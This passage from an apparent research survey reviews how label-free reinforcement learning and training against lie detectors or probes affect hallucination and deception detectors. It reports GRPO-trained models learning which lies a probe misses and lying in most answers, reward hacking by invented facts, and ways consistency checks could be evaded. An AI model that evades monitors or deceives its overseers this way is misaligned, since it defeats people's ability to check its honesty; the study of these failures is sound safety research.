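*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) models training when votes can go either way as a race between the two leading answers. Early on, chance decides which answer wins each vote. Once one has a clear lead, it wins nearly every vote, and the reward widens the lead further.

Let ζ be the initial gap between the two leaders, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For small steps and a small gap, the runner-up ends up winning with probability

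P(Y > ζ / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable, η is the step size and σ summarizes the noise that the votes contribute along the way. In their illustrative example, with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of simulated runs. By the same formula, doubling the initial gap would lower that to about 15%, and steps four times as large would raise it to about 40%. So the proposition of Zhang, Yao and colleagues describes the likeliest outcome for a question with two close leaders, not a certain one.

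In a real network the answers share weights, so when training lowers the probability of the less likely answers, it can also lower one of the two leading answers more than the other. The answer that starts slightly ahead can therefore be the one expected to lose. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training and used it to predict which answer the model would settle on for each question. They tested the predictions on three models with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The predictions beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

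Hwang and colleagues counted a question as locked when one answer reached a probability of 95%. At that level, ten samples all give the same answer 60% of the time, and at least nine do 91% of the time. In the question sets trained for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked, and no other answer ever overtook the leading one. A wrong answer that locks in becomes a self-consistent error that more training of the same kind will not undo. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work from 2026 by Lin and colleagues, which similarly found that the correct answer survives for a while as a minority, after which a wrong majority is nearly irreversible.

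### Runs that collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on three sets of problems. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 solutions per problem. They measured accuracy on competition problems left out of training.

On two of the sets, majority-vote training peaked at about the same accuracy as training with correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy roughly doubled and peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final accuracy with correct answers. Accuracy then fell steeply, and at the same moment the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. With correct answers, accuracy kept improving slowly.

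By step 1,200, the model was ending its responses with the answer 1, regardless of the problem. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps at this rate, so the decline began before the model had seen most problems once, and repetition cannot explain it. On MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, the model collapsed only after more than two passes. A larger general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was stable on MATH but also collapsed on DAPO.

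Rahman and colleagues found a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. They print two responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answers 0. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every sample in the group also gave 0 as its final answer. Two examples don't establish that the model answered 0 to every question, although they describe the answer as independent of the problem.

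Of the models tested with majority-vote reward, only the one specialized in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, made lasting improvements. On a Llama model, rewards rose while accuracy fell. Training on self-certainty did worse, collapsing in every setting, including after about 200 steps on the mathematics model.

An operator would soon catch a model that answers 0 or 1 to everything, because comparing its answers to different questions exposes the fault at once. Other detectors would probably flag such failures too. After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random words before its final answer, which should register as high perplexity. In the science examples, the reasoning contradicts the answer. Only a detector that compares several final answers to the same question would miss these failures.

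### Agreement that outruns accuracy

A model is more worrying for a detector if it still gives sensible-looking answers that differ between questions, but no longer varies its answer to a given question when it is wrong. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report what looks like such a case in *From the Inside Out*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using majority votes as labels. Agreement within each group rose much faster than it did with correct labels and soon reached its maximum. Accuracy then levelled off at around step 125.

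Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% in the majority-vote run, so Yang, Xia and colleagues go too far when they write that the added consistency did not turn into accuracy. With correct labels, accuracy reached 62.7%, although that run was trained on the test answers. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 80.4% in the majority-vote run and reached 90.8% with correct labels.

These figures suggest how training can improve a model while making a consistency detector much worse. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if agreement really was close to 100%, the trained model consistently gave the same wrong answer on about 23 of them. As a hypothetical example, if a detector caught 80% of errors before training and 10% after, it would have missed about 6 of roughly 28 errors before training and 21 of 23 after. The number of missed errors would have tripled even though accuracy also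 tripled.

Shafayat and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on the same 30 problems. Accuracy did not collapse, and the model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem. They suggest that a small set prevents collapse because the reward no longer changes the model once it has a stable answer to each problem, whereas a large set keeps supplying new problems on which a universal answer would be rewarded. This stability does not help a consistency-based detector, because the model's wrong answers are as consistent as its right ones.

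### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training can fix questions that the model usually gets wrong, so wrong majorities do not simply reinforce themselves. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that problems left out of training gained a correct majority at about three times the rate expected from chance variation between samples.

Their explanation is that each training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to weights that all the problems share, so looking at one question at a time is misleading. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other problems accounted for the rest.

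Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 mathematics problems. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems. They calculated that the update from the whole batch still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those 76, because what the model learned from the other problems outweighed the wrong label.

This works only if wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions. A hundred pushes of equal strength in random directions add up to a push of about ten, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred. To make this exact, Wilson and colleagues calculate R, the part of the error at right angles to the correct update, relative to the size of that update:

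R² = ε (s²ₑ/s²₉) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ₉].

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of problems whose majority answer is wrong. The errors have typical size sₑ, and the correct updates have typical size s₉. The values ρₑ and ρ₉ measure how closely two errors, or two correct updates, point in the same direction, with 0 meaning that the directions are unrelated.

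In an example batch of 256 problems, 30% have a wrong majority, the sizes are equal and ρ₉ is 0.022, which is close to the measured value. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.21 and shrinks towards 0 as the batch grows. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct updates, R is 0.35, and no batch size brings it below 0.30.

The measured errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct updates, about what a random reward would give. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within the margin of error. A test with corrupted labels supports the explanation. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random shortened the step without changing its direction, but the direction was destroyed when the same share of flips targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses.

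This is consistent with the collapses because Wilson and colleagues claim only a local match. The two updates agreed at each checkpoint they examined, but training with correct labels still ended ahead. They expect majority votes to fail when errors are shared, as with popular misconceptions, or when training repeats the same problems until the errors add up. Giving the same answer to every problem is a shared error of this kind, because once a model has begun to answer 1 to many problems, the wrong votes all push it towards 1.

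Batch size may also have mattered. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal begins to dominate at around 40 to 50 problems per batch, and Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16. But that estimate comes from a different model, and errors can also cancel over successive small steps.

Their account applies less well to the questions usually used to test hallucination detectors. The experiments used mathematics, where practice on one problem can teach a method that solves another. Learning when one bridge opened doesn't help a model work out when a different bridge opened. For isolated facts, training on other questions would therefore do much less to correct a wrong vote, and the proposition's one-question account may be more accurate. None of these groups trained on a large set of such questions.

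### Easier problems, fixed labels and better preparation

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that models collapse sooner on hard problems because agreeing becomes easier than solving them. To test this, they trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO dataset. In one version they selected problems by how often the original model was right. In another they selected them by how many of the model's answers matched its most common answer, which requires no answer key. The model did not collapse in either version during three passes through the data, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained with correct answers on the full dataset.

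The easy problems also left little to exploit. In the run Shafayat and colleagues examined, the reward climbed to about 0.9 almost immediately and stayed there, so the model received a weak signal from then on. They say the model could still collapse with longer training.

Another remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and store them as labels. This kept training stable at a similar accuracy. Giving every problem the same answer no longer works, because a response of 1 gets no reward when the stored label is 37. But training still rewards the model for repeating a wrong stored label, as in the fixed-label example above.

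The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Accuracy on all the tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set, 1% of DAPO, was enough to choose when to stop, though the training is then no longer label-free.

The model's earlier training also matters. Llama 3.2 3B had gained nothing from majority-vote training on mathematics, so Rahman and colleagues trained it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning before the reinforcement learning. Majority votes then produced real gains, which were larger if the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help.

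They attribute the difference to how often a model's reasoning supports its answer, which a language-model judge assessed. In a related experiment with correct labels and only eight training problems, Llama's responses were more varied than those of the Qwen models, but it generalized worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with varied samples is a safe candidate for this kind of training.

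### Asking for agreement in more than one way

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder for a model to earn the reward without solving the problem. One version rewords every question and uses the majority answer to each wording as the label for the other. A second takes its labels from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model being trained, so a model that suddenly starts giving the same answer to every question gets no reward at first. A third combines the two.

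The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Correct labels | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Labels from rewordings | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Labels from a slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
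| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

The new rewards did better than majority vote on three benchmarks and worse on the hardest one. Their main advantage is stable training, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report in setups where other label-free rewards collapsed.

Rewordings and a slow teacher make collapse harder to reach but don't remove it. A model that answers 1 to every question also answers 1 to every rewording, and a slow teacher would eventually give the same answer. Training on agreement between wordings also rewards the model for removing the variation that a detector measures when it rewords a question. If the shared answer is wrong, detectors that reword questions lose their signal, as do those that only resample.

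Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead look for agreement within each solution. At every step of the reasoning, their method checks which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that answer matched the solution's own final answer at 82% of steps in correct solutions, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. The method rewards solutions in which this match appears early and stays steady.

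In its training runs, this reward stayed more accurate than majority vote, but the gain in final accuracy was small: 68.2% against 67.8% on MATH-500 for a three-billion-parameter model. A model could also exploit the reward by settling on an answer before it starts to reason, which would earn a perfect score.

Yang, Xia and colleagues give less weight to questions that draw very few distinct answers, so that the model gains less from giving uniform answers. Together with a better way of choosing the label, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%, still far below the 62.7% reached with correct labels.

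### What a detector would measure afterwards

None of these seven studies appears to have run a hallucination detector on a model before and after training. They report rewards, accuracy and, in some cases, the variety of the responses.

A fully collapsed model, which earns a reward of 1 on every question, needs no separate test of count-based semantic entropy. Its samples for each question all agree, so the detector can do no better than guessing.

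A smaller loss of variety is harder to interpret, because training with correct labels also causes it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues measured the entropy of the words in a small Qwen model's reasoning on MATH. It was 0.150 before training, 0.065 after majority-vote training and 0.033 after training with correct labels. The two trained models were about equally accurate. So a drop in entropy does not show that training rewarded agreement, and it does not measure whether the model's final answers to the same question still differ.

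The average reward also doesn't show whether the detector still works. Suppose a trained model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its average agreement with itself, which is the reward, is 0.9. Agreement might be 1 on each of the 80 correct answers and 0.5 on each of the 20 wrong ones, which gives the detector a perfect AUROC of 1. Or it might be 0.9 on every question, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Telling these cases apart requires scoring the detector on labelled answers from the trained model and comparing the result with its score on the original model's answers.

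## Training runs with a lie detector in the loop

Majority-vote training rewards agreement without using a detector. In other experiments, researchers fed a detector's verdicts into training and measured whether the model became honest or learned to evade the detector. These detectors are mostly probes and some language-model judges. None checks consistency, so the results apply to consistency-based detectors only by analogy.

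The practice is controversial because a model may keep misbehaving in ways the detector misses. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues that researchers should study the practice, but is unsure whether using it on leading models would do more good than harm.

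### The DolusChat experiment

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used frontier language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing unusual has happened, with a mention of a 12% rise in usage. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

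The experiment simulates a developer with two kinds of labeller. Expensive labellers recognize lies and reject them, while cheap ones prefer lies unless something alerts them. The developer uses a lie detector to decide who labels what:

1. Train a probe on 5% of the examples, using correct labels. The probe reads the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of an answer.
2. Run the probe on the remaining answers. Send flagged answers to the expensive labellers and the rest to the cheap ones.
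3. Give an unflagged lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1.
4. Convert each pair of rewards into a preference, where the chance of preferring the truth is exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)).
5. Train the model on these preferences.

Under this formula, labellers prefer a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the lie is unflagged and 12% of the time if it is flagged. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for flagged lies, which doesn't follow from their formula. The probe affects training only through these labels.

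Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms, GRPO and DPO. With GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that the reward model scored above the group's average. With DPO, the language model learned directly from the fixed pairs in the dataset and wrote no answers during training. Both algorithms penalized KL divergence from the starting model, a Llama model that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

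### When the models lied

With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it flags. At low rates the model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and at rates above 90% it was mostly honest. The switch came at a rate somewhere between 60% and 75%; Cundy and Gleave give different figures in different parts of the paper. DPO models lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. The original Llama lied in 22%, so DPO mostly avoided making the model more dishonest.

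They examined three of the trained models more closely, using 100 prompts each:

| Algorithm | Detector's true-positive rate | Average reward for a lie (truth earns 1) | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |

The third column follows from the rewards. If the detector flags a share T of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever T is above one third. At T = 57%, a model that lied while ignoring the detector would have earned more by being honest. The GRPO model lied 93% of the time because it had learned which lies the detector misses, and almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Many of its lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but raised more false alarms.

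Cundy and Gleave ran the probe on the original model's activations both for the labels and for these results, even when scoring the trained model's answers. The trained model could therefore evade the probe only through the text it produced, not by changing its internal representations.

### Why detection rate, exploration and regularization matter

The detection rate determines how much the reward model can learn about evasion. Given 60,000 lies, a detector that flags 57% misses about 26,000, while one that flags 95% misses 3,000. With few examples of missed lies, the reward model can't learn what they have in common, and it tends to score them as low as the lies the detector flags.

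In one variation, Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the exact rewards instead of on preferences. The reward model recognized about 70% of unflagged lies when the detector's true-positive rate was 60%, but almost none when the rate was close to 100%. GRPO also needed a better detector to produce honesty in this variation, so a reward model that learns faster makes evasion easier. Recognition may not fully explain the lying, though. When the true-positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, recognition rose only from 35% to 55%, while lying jumped from about 25% to 90%. This may be because an optimizer favours whichever answer scores higher, so a small change in the scores can reverse which one it favours.

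Exploration matters because a model that writes its own answers can discover evasive wordings that are not in the dataset. GRPO samples eight answers per question and reinforces the ones that get past the detector. DPO uses only one fixed pair of answers per question, so the model can learn how often labellers prefer lies but not easily which lies get past the detector. With the 82% detector, a model that lied as often as the labellers preferred lies would lie 23% of the time. The DPO model lied 15% of the time, so it shows no sign of having learned to evade the detector.

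A smaller experiment also suggests that DPO leaves detectors usable. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a toxicity probe to choose the preferred answers. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.977 on the trained model. They ran the experiment only once, on a one-billion-parameter model.

The KL penalty discourages evasive answers because they are unlike what the starting model would write. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught 91%, the penalty made much less difference. At the weakest penalty setting, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

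The penalty is weak at its default weight of 0.1. By the formula in the previous section, an answer that earns 1 more reward than another has its relative odds multiplied by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight. That factor is 2.7 at a weight of 1 but about 22,000 at 0.1. If the reward model had learned the labellers' rewards accurately, a perfect optimizer at the default weight would choose undetected lies even if they were rare at the start. Some of the honesty may therefore depend on the reward model's mistakes or on training stopping early.

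### Larger models and a stricter judge

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. The larger models seem to have done better partly because they lied less before reinforcement learning began. In most of the experiments, the starting model's rate of lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did.

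Lying rose more gradually here as the detection rate fell. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they held the KL divergence constant and to shorter training of the reward model.

They also found that the 2025 judge, GPT-4o with a simple prompt, missed many lies of omission. In one case, a curator asks whether a museum's collection is ready for a gala, and the model doesn't mention that a prized vase is probably counterfeit. With a stricter prompt, the measured share of deceptive answers from one trained model rose from 57.5% to 74%. A human reviewer agreed with the stricter prompt's verdict in 28 of the 33 cases where the two prompts gave different results. The lying rates reported in 2025 are therefore probably too low, especially for the evasive models.

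A detector that catches 99% of lies can also flag many truthful answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on a different dataset, it flagged about half of the truthful DolusChat answers for Llama 8B.

### Penalties during reinforcement learning

A developer can also penalize each answer the detector flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. One task rewarded short biographies for detail, accuracy and quality. Without a detector, the model learned to add invented facts, and a penalty based on a probe did nothing to stop this. The probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the RL run. An improved set-up with the probe reduced hallucination only slightly, while one with a more capable language-model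 judge and a lower threshold suppressed it completely.

On a coding task, Wong and colleagues compared real detectors with simulated ones that made errors at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. The model can learn to produce the particular kinds of output that a real detector misses, but it can't exploit random errors. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

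The model first exploited gaps already present in the coding probe, and only later changed its internal representations in ways that lowered the probe's score. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, prevented the change in representations but not the exploitation of existing gaps.

Refitting the probe during training can make training against it more effective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) computes the training loss directly from a probe's score. With a fixed probe for harmful content, the loss fell to zero while the model kept complying with many harmful requests. Refitting the probe on labelled examples after each update substantially reduced compliance, though some answers became garbled. The same method with dishonesty probes raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on MASK, which tests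 whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The answers stayed coherent, and newly fitted probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly.

Rewards from a fixed probe can also reduce hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract doubtful claims, using rewards from probes that read a frozen copy of the original model. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model's unaided writing. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote. The model made about as many claims as before, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the reduction. Prasad and colleagues warn that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an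 interest in the method.

### Does a failed probe mean the truth is gone?

A probe can also fail when nobody trains against it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning never optimized against the probe, but the probe's mean AUROC across four models still fell to 0.376 outside its training domain. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the mean is within one standard error of chance (0.5) and is weak evidence that the models had learned to hide the truth.

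Jayabahu argues that such a probe may never have measured truth. To demonstrate this, he built a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe fitted only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one.

With a rival, the true and prescribed answers are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 for the truth, even if the model still represents the truth.

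Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's last layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so those activations still encoded the truth.

This second probe had the advantage of about twice as many examples and correct labels for conversations in which the model lies. A developer who has not yet caught a model lying may not have such labels. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The second kind of probe again recovered the bit, but Jayabahu could not train a model to lie reliably in that version.

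Jayabahu did not test the models that Taufeeque and colleagues used and does not claim to explain their result. Ordinary drift could also have caused that result. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), continued training moved information to different directions in a model's activations, and a simple realignment that needed no labels restored the probes in all nine cases. Fitting new probes on both honest and deceptive answers from the original four models would help show whether those models still represented the truth.

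### What carries over to a consistency detector

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments with SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, so the rest of this section is inference.

The detection rate is the clearest problem. If a third of a model's errors are self-consistent, and the detector catches none of these but 90% of the rest, its overall true-positive rate is 60%. That is low enough that training with GRPO might teach the model to evade the detector. Under the DolusChat rewards, each self-consistent error would score 2, the maximum. These errors also follow a pattern that is easy to learn, because each is an answer the model repeats, whereas the simulated detectors' errors were random.

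Consistency-based detectors should also be easier to evade. The DolusChat models had to find wordings that lowered a probe's score, but a model can improve its consistency score by giving the same false answer more often, without rewording it. Reinforcement learning already tends to concentrate probability on rewarded answers, and majority-vote training sometimes did this to the point where the model gave the same answer to every question.

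If a consistency detector draws its samples from the model in training, an update can raise the score just by making the model repeat itself. A developer could prevent this by drawing the samples from a frozen copy of the original model, much as Cundy and Gleave ran their probe on the original activations. But the best-scoring answer would then be whichever one the frozen copy gives most often, whether or not it is true.

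A KL penalty should help on questions where the starting model's wrong answers vary, because it slows the loss of that variation. It would do little about errors the starting model already repeats, because keeping the model close to its starting point preserves them too. Training on fixed answers, as DPO does, would probably protect the detector less than it did on DolusChat, because it limits the search for evasive wordings and a model can repeat an answer without any search.

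A consistency detector that reads only the answers isn't affected by drift in the model's activations, but it has a version of the ambiguity Jayabahu describes. On questions that a model usually gets right, the model's stable answers are nearly always true, so good results on those questions can't show whether the detector is detecting truth or only stability. Refitting on labelled errors kept the honesty probes useful, but semantic entropy has no direct equivalent, because no threshold separates a repeated false answer from a repeated true one.

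## Tests of checks that the optimizer does not control

A detector needs evidence that stays the same when the model's answers change to tell a repeated false answer from a repeated true one. This evidence can come from a second model, a document or a calculation. Such checks often beat resampling on ordinary errors, but researchers have rarely tested them against attacks. Two methods from image classification have stronger support: one trains the detector on attacked images, and the other derives a mathematical guarantee from agreement under noise.

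### Rewordings and a second model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, looked for errors that resampling misses. Asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", the model they tested kept answering no and inventing factors. Asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes. Their method uses both rewordings and a second model, called the verifier:

1. Have a language model write ten rewordings of the question, and discard any that change its meaning.
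2. Put the rewordings to the original model. Put the original question and the rewordings to the verifier.
3. Ask a language model whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. A Yes counts as 0 and a No as 1.
4. Average the results within each group and add the averages, with an adjustable weight on the verifier's share.

Step 3 compares pairs because a rewording can reverse the correct answer. "Yes, it is prime" agrees with "No, it has no other factors".

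The table gives AUROCs for GPT-3.5 on two sets of 250 questions. HotpotQA requires combining facts, and Natural Questions comes from Google searches.

| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one prompt | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rewordings, same model | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Verifier with 7 billion parameters | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Verifier with 33 billion parameters | 0.880 | 0.727 |
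| Rewordings and the larger verifier | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The verifier helped on HotpotQA but did not improve on rewording alone on Natural Questions. On a test of only false answers about US senators, rewording caught 97%. The two verifiers caught 21% and 46% because they declined to answer many of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues also report AUROCs above 0.99 for rewordings alone on two sets of yes-or-no questions. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the correct answer is always yes in one set and always no in the other. A model that called every number prime would get a perfect score on the first set.

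With n samples per group, the full method needs n calls to the original model and 2n to the verifier, plus calls to write and compare the rewordings. The gains shrink after about five rewordings.

### Asking the verifier only when in doubt

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether a better formula could detect hallucinations more accurately from one model's samples. A neural network was trained on the entailment scores between every pair of ten samples, using labels that marked which answers were hallucinated. It did little better than the best existing formulas, so resampling one model seems to be near its limit on such questions. Adding comparisons with a verifier's samples raised that limit, even when the verifier was the weaker model.

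To reduce calls to the verifier, the method first measures the average disagreement among the original model's samples. It accepts the answer if disagreement is below a lower threshold, flags it if disagreement is above an upper threshold, and uses the verifier only when disagreement falls between the two. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on two datasets and 0.07 on a third. Keeping 95% of that gain required using the verifier on 72% to 87% of questions, while keeping 70% required using it on 40% to 49%.

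Against an optimizer, this method skips verifier calls where they are needed. A false answer that the model repeats in every sample produces almost no disagreement, so the method accepts it without calling the verifier. Xue and colleagues designed the method for ordinary errors and acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee a true answer.

An operator could close the gap by setting the lower threshold to zero, so that no answer passes unless the verifier has checked it. Checking a random tenth of the answers on which the samples agree would take fewer verifier calls. If 50 users receive the same planted falsehood, this gives the verifier a 99.5% chance of checking it at least once, though the first few users would probably get no protection.

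### How often models share an error

A verifier is useful only where its errors differ from the original model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

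Those percentages exclude questions that the verifier answers correctly, which are the ones where it helps. If a verifier is wrong on half of the original model's errors and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it confirms 30% of the errors. Free-text answers can be wrong in many more ways, and the two models that Tan and colleagues compared shared few self-consistent errors.

Even in free text, different models sometimes make up the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, a 2026 study of code that models wrote in the language Rust, reports that 55% of hallucinations about software modules occurred in more than one model, compared with 25% of other hallucinations.

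*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the most favourable case for asking several models. For each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, a panel of four models tried to pick the right answer from 12 candidate solutions, all written by one model. The panel's most common answer was right on 17 problems, compared with 11 for a majority vote among the candidates.

Liu also calculates how often every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect. Let p be the models' accuracy on a particular question, M the number of models, and s the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. The share of undetectable errors is

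sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ],

where E is the average over questions. Suppose four models are right half the time and s is 0.5. If every question is equally hard, the share is 0.4%. If the models have 90% accuracy on half the questions and 10% on the rest, it rises to 2.1%, because they now tend to fail together. The measured share was 0% on AIME, 3% on graduate science questions and 14% on MMLU-Pro, where ten fixed options make wrong answers more likely to coincide.

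Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, that is 2.2. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous errors may be rarer on plain factual questions.

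Choosing a verifier whose text has different patterns from that of the model it checks might reduce the overlap in their errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their texts compress together, after correcting for how often each character occurs. The score for shared wrong answers, where 0 is chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. It hardly varied with how much a pair's answers differed in meaning. They did not test whether choosing models by compression similarity improves a detector.

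### Attacks on several models at once

Nobody seems to have published an attack on SAC3 or any other cross-model hallucination check. The closest test was an attack on EMPIR, an image-classification defence that takes a majority vote among three models. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three models' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% with changes of about 8/255. This simplest objective was enough, although they had expected to need a better one because an attack has to fool only two of the three models.

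Some text attacks also work on models the attacker never optimized against. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025), code designed to make GPT-4o misread a program also consistently misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a manipulative prompt style that cut accuracy on yes-or-no questions to below 0.5% on all ten models tested. A verifier that receives the attacker's prompt unchanged may therefore make the same error. Giving it only a plain restatement of the question should help, but this too needs testing.

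A second model used as a verifier should be more useful against a model-side attacker, who can change the first model's weights but not the verifier's. To pass the check, the attacker would need a falsehood that the verifier also gives. Min and colleagues recommend cross-model evidence or outside documents for this reason, though they tested neither.

A fixed verifier blocks the easiest way to exploit the reward. A model that answers 1 to every question would rarely match the verifier's answers, whereas the slow teacher in *Co-rewarding* would eventually follow the trained model and answer 1 as well. But the trained model can still learn to copy the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier is right on 80% of questions, a model that copies it perfectly earns the full reward while getting 20% wrong, and the check catches none of those errors. To measure them, the developer would need another verifier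 that was kept out of training.

### Documents and calculations

A retrieval-based check compares the answer with documents it retrieves from a collection. It can catch false answers that a model gives consistently, because repeating an answer doesn't change the documents. But an attacker can alter the documents, and a checker that searches the same collection as the original model may retrieve the same false evidence.

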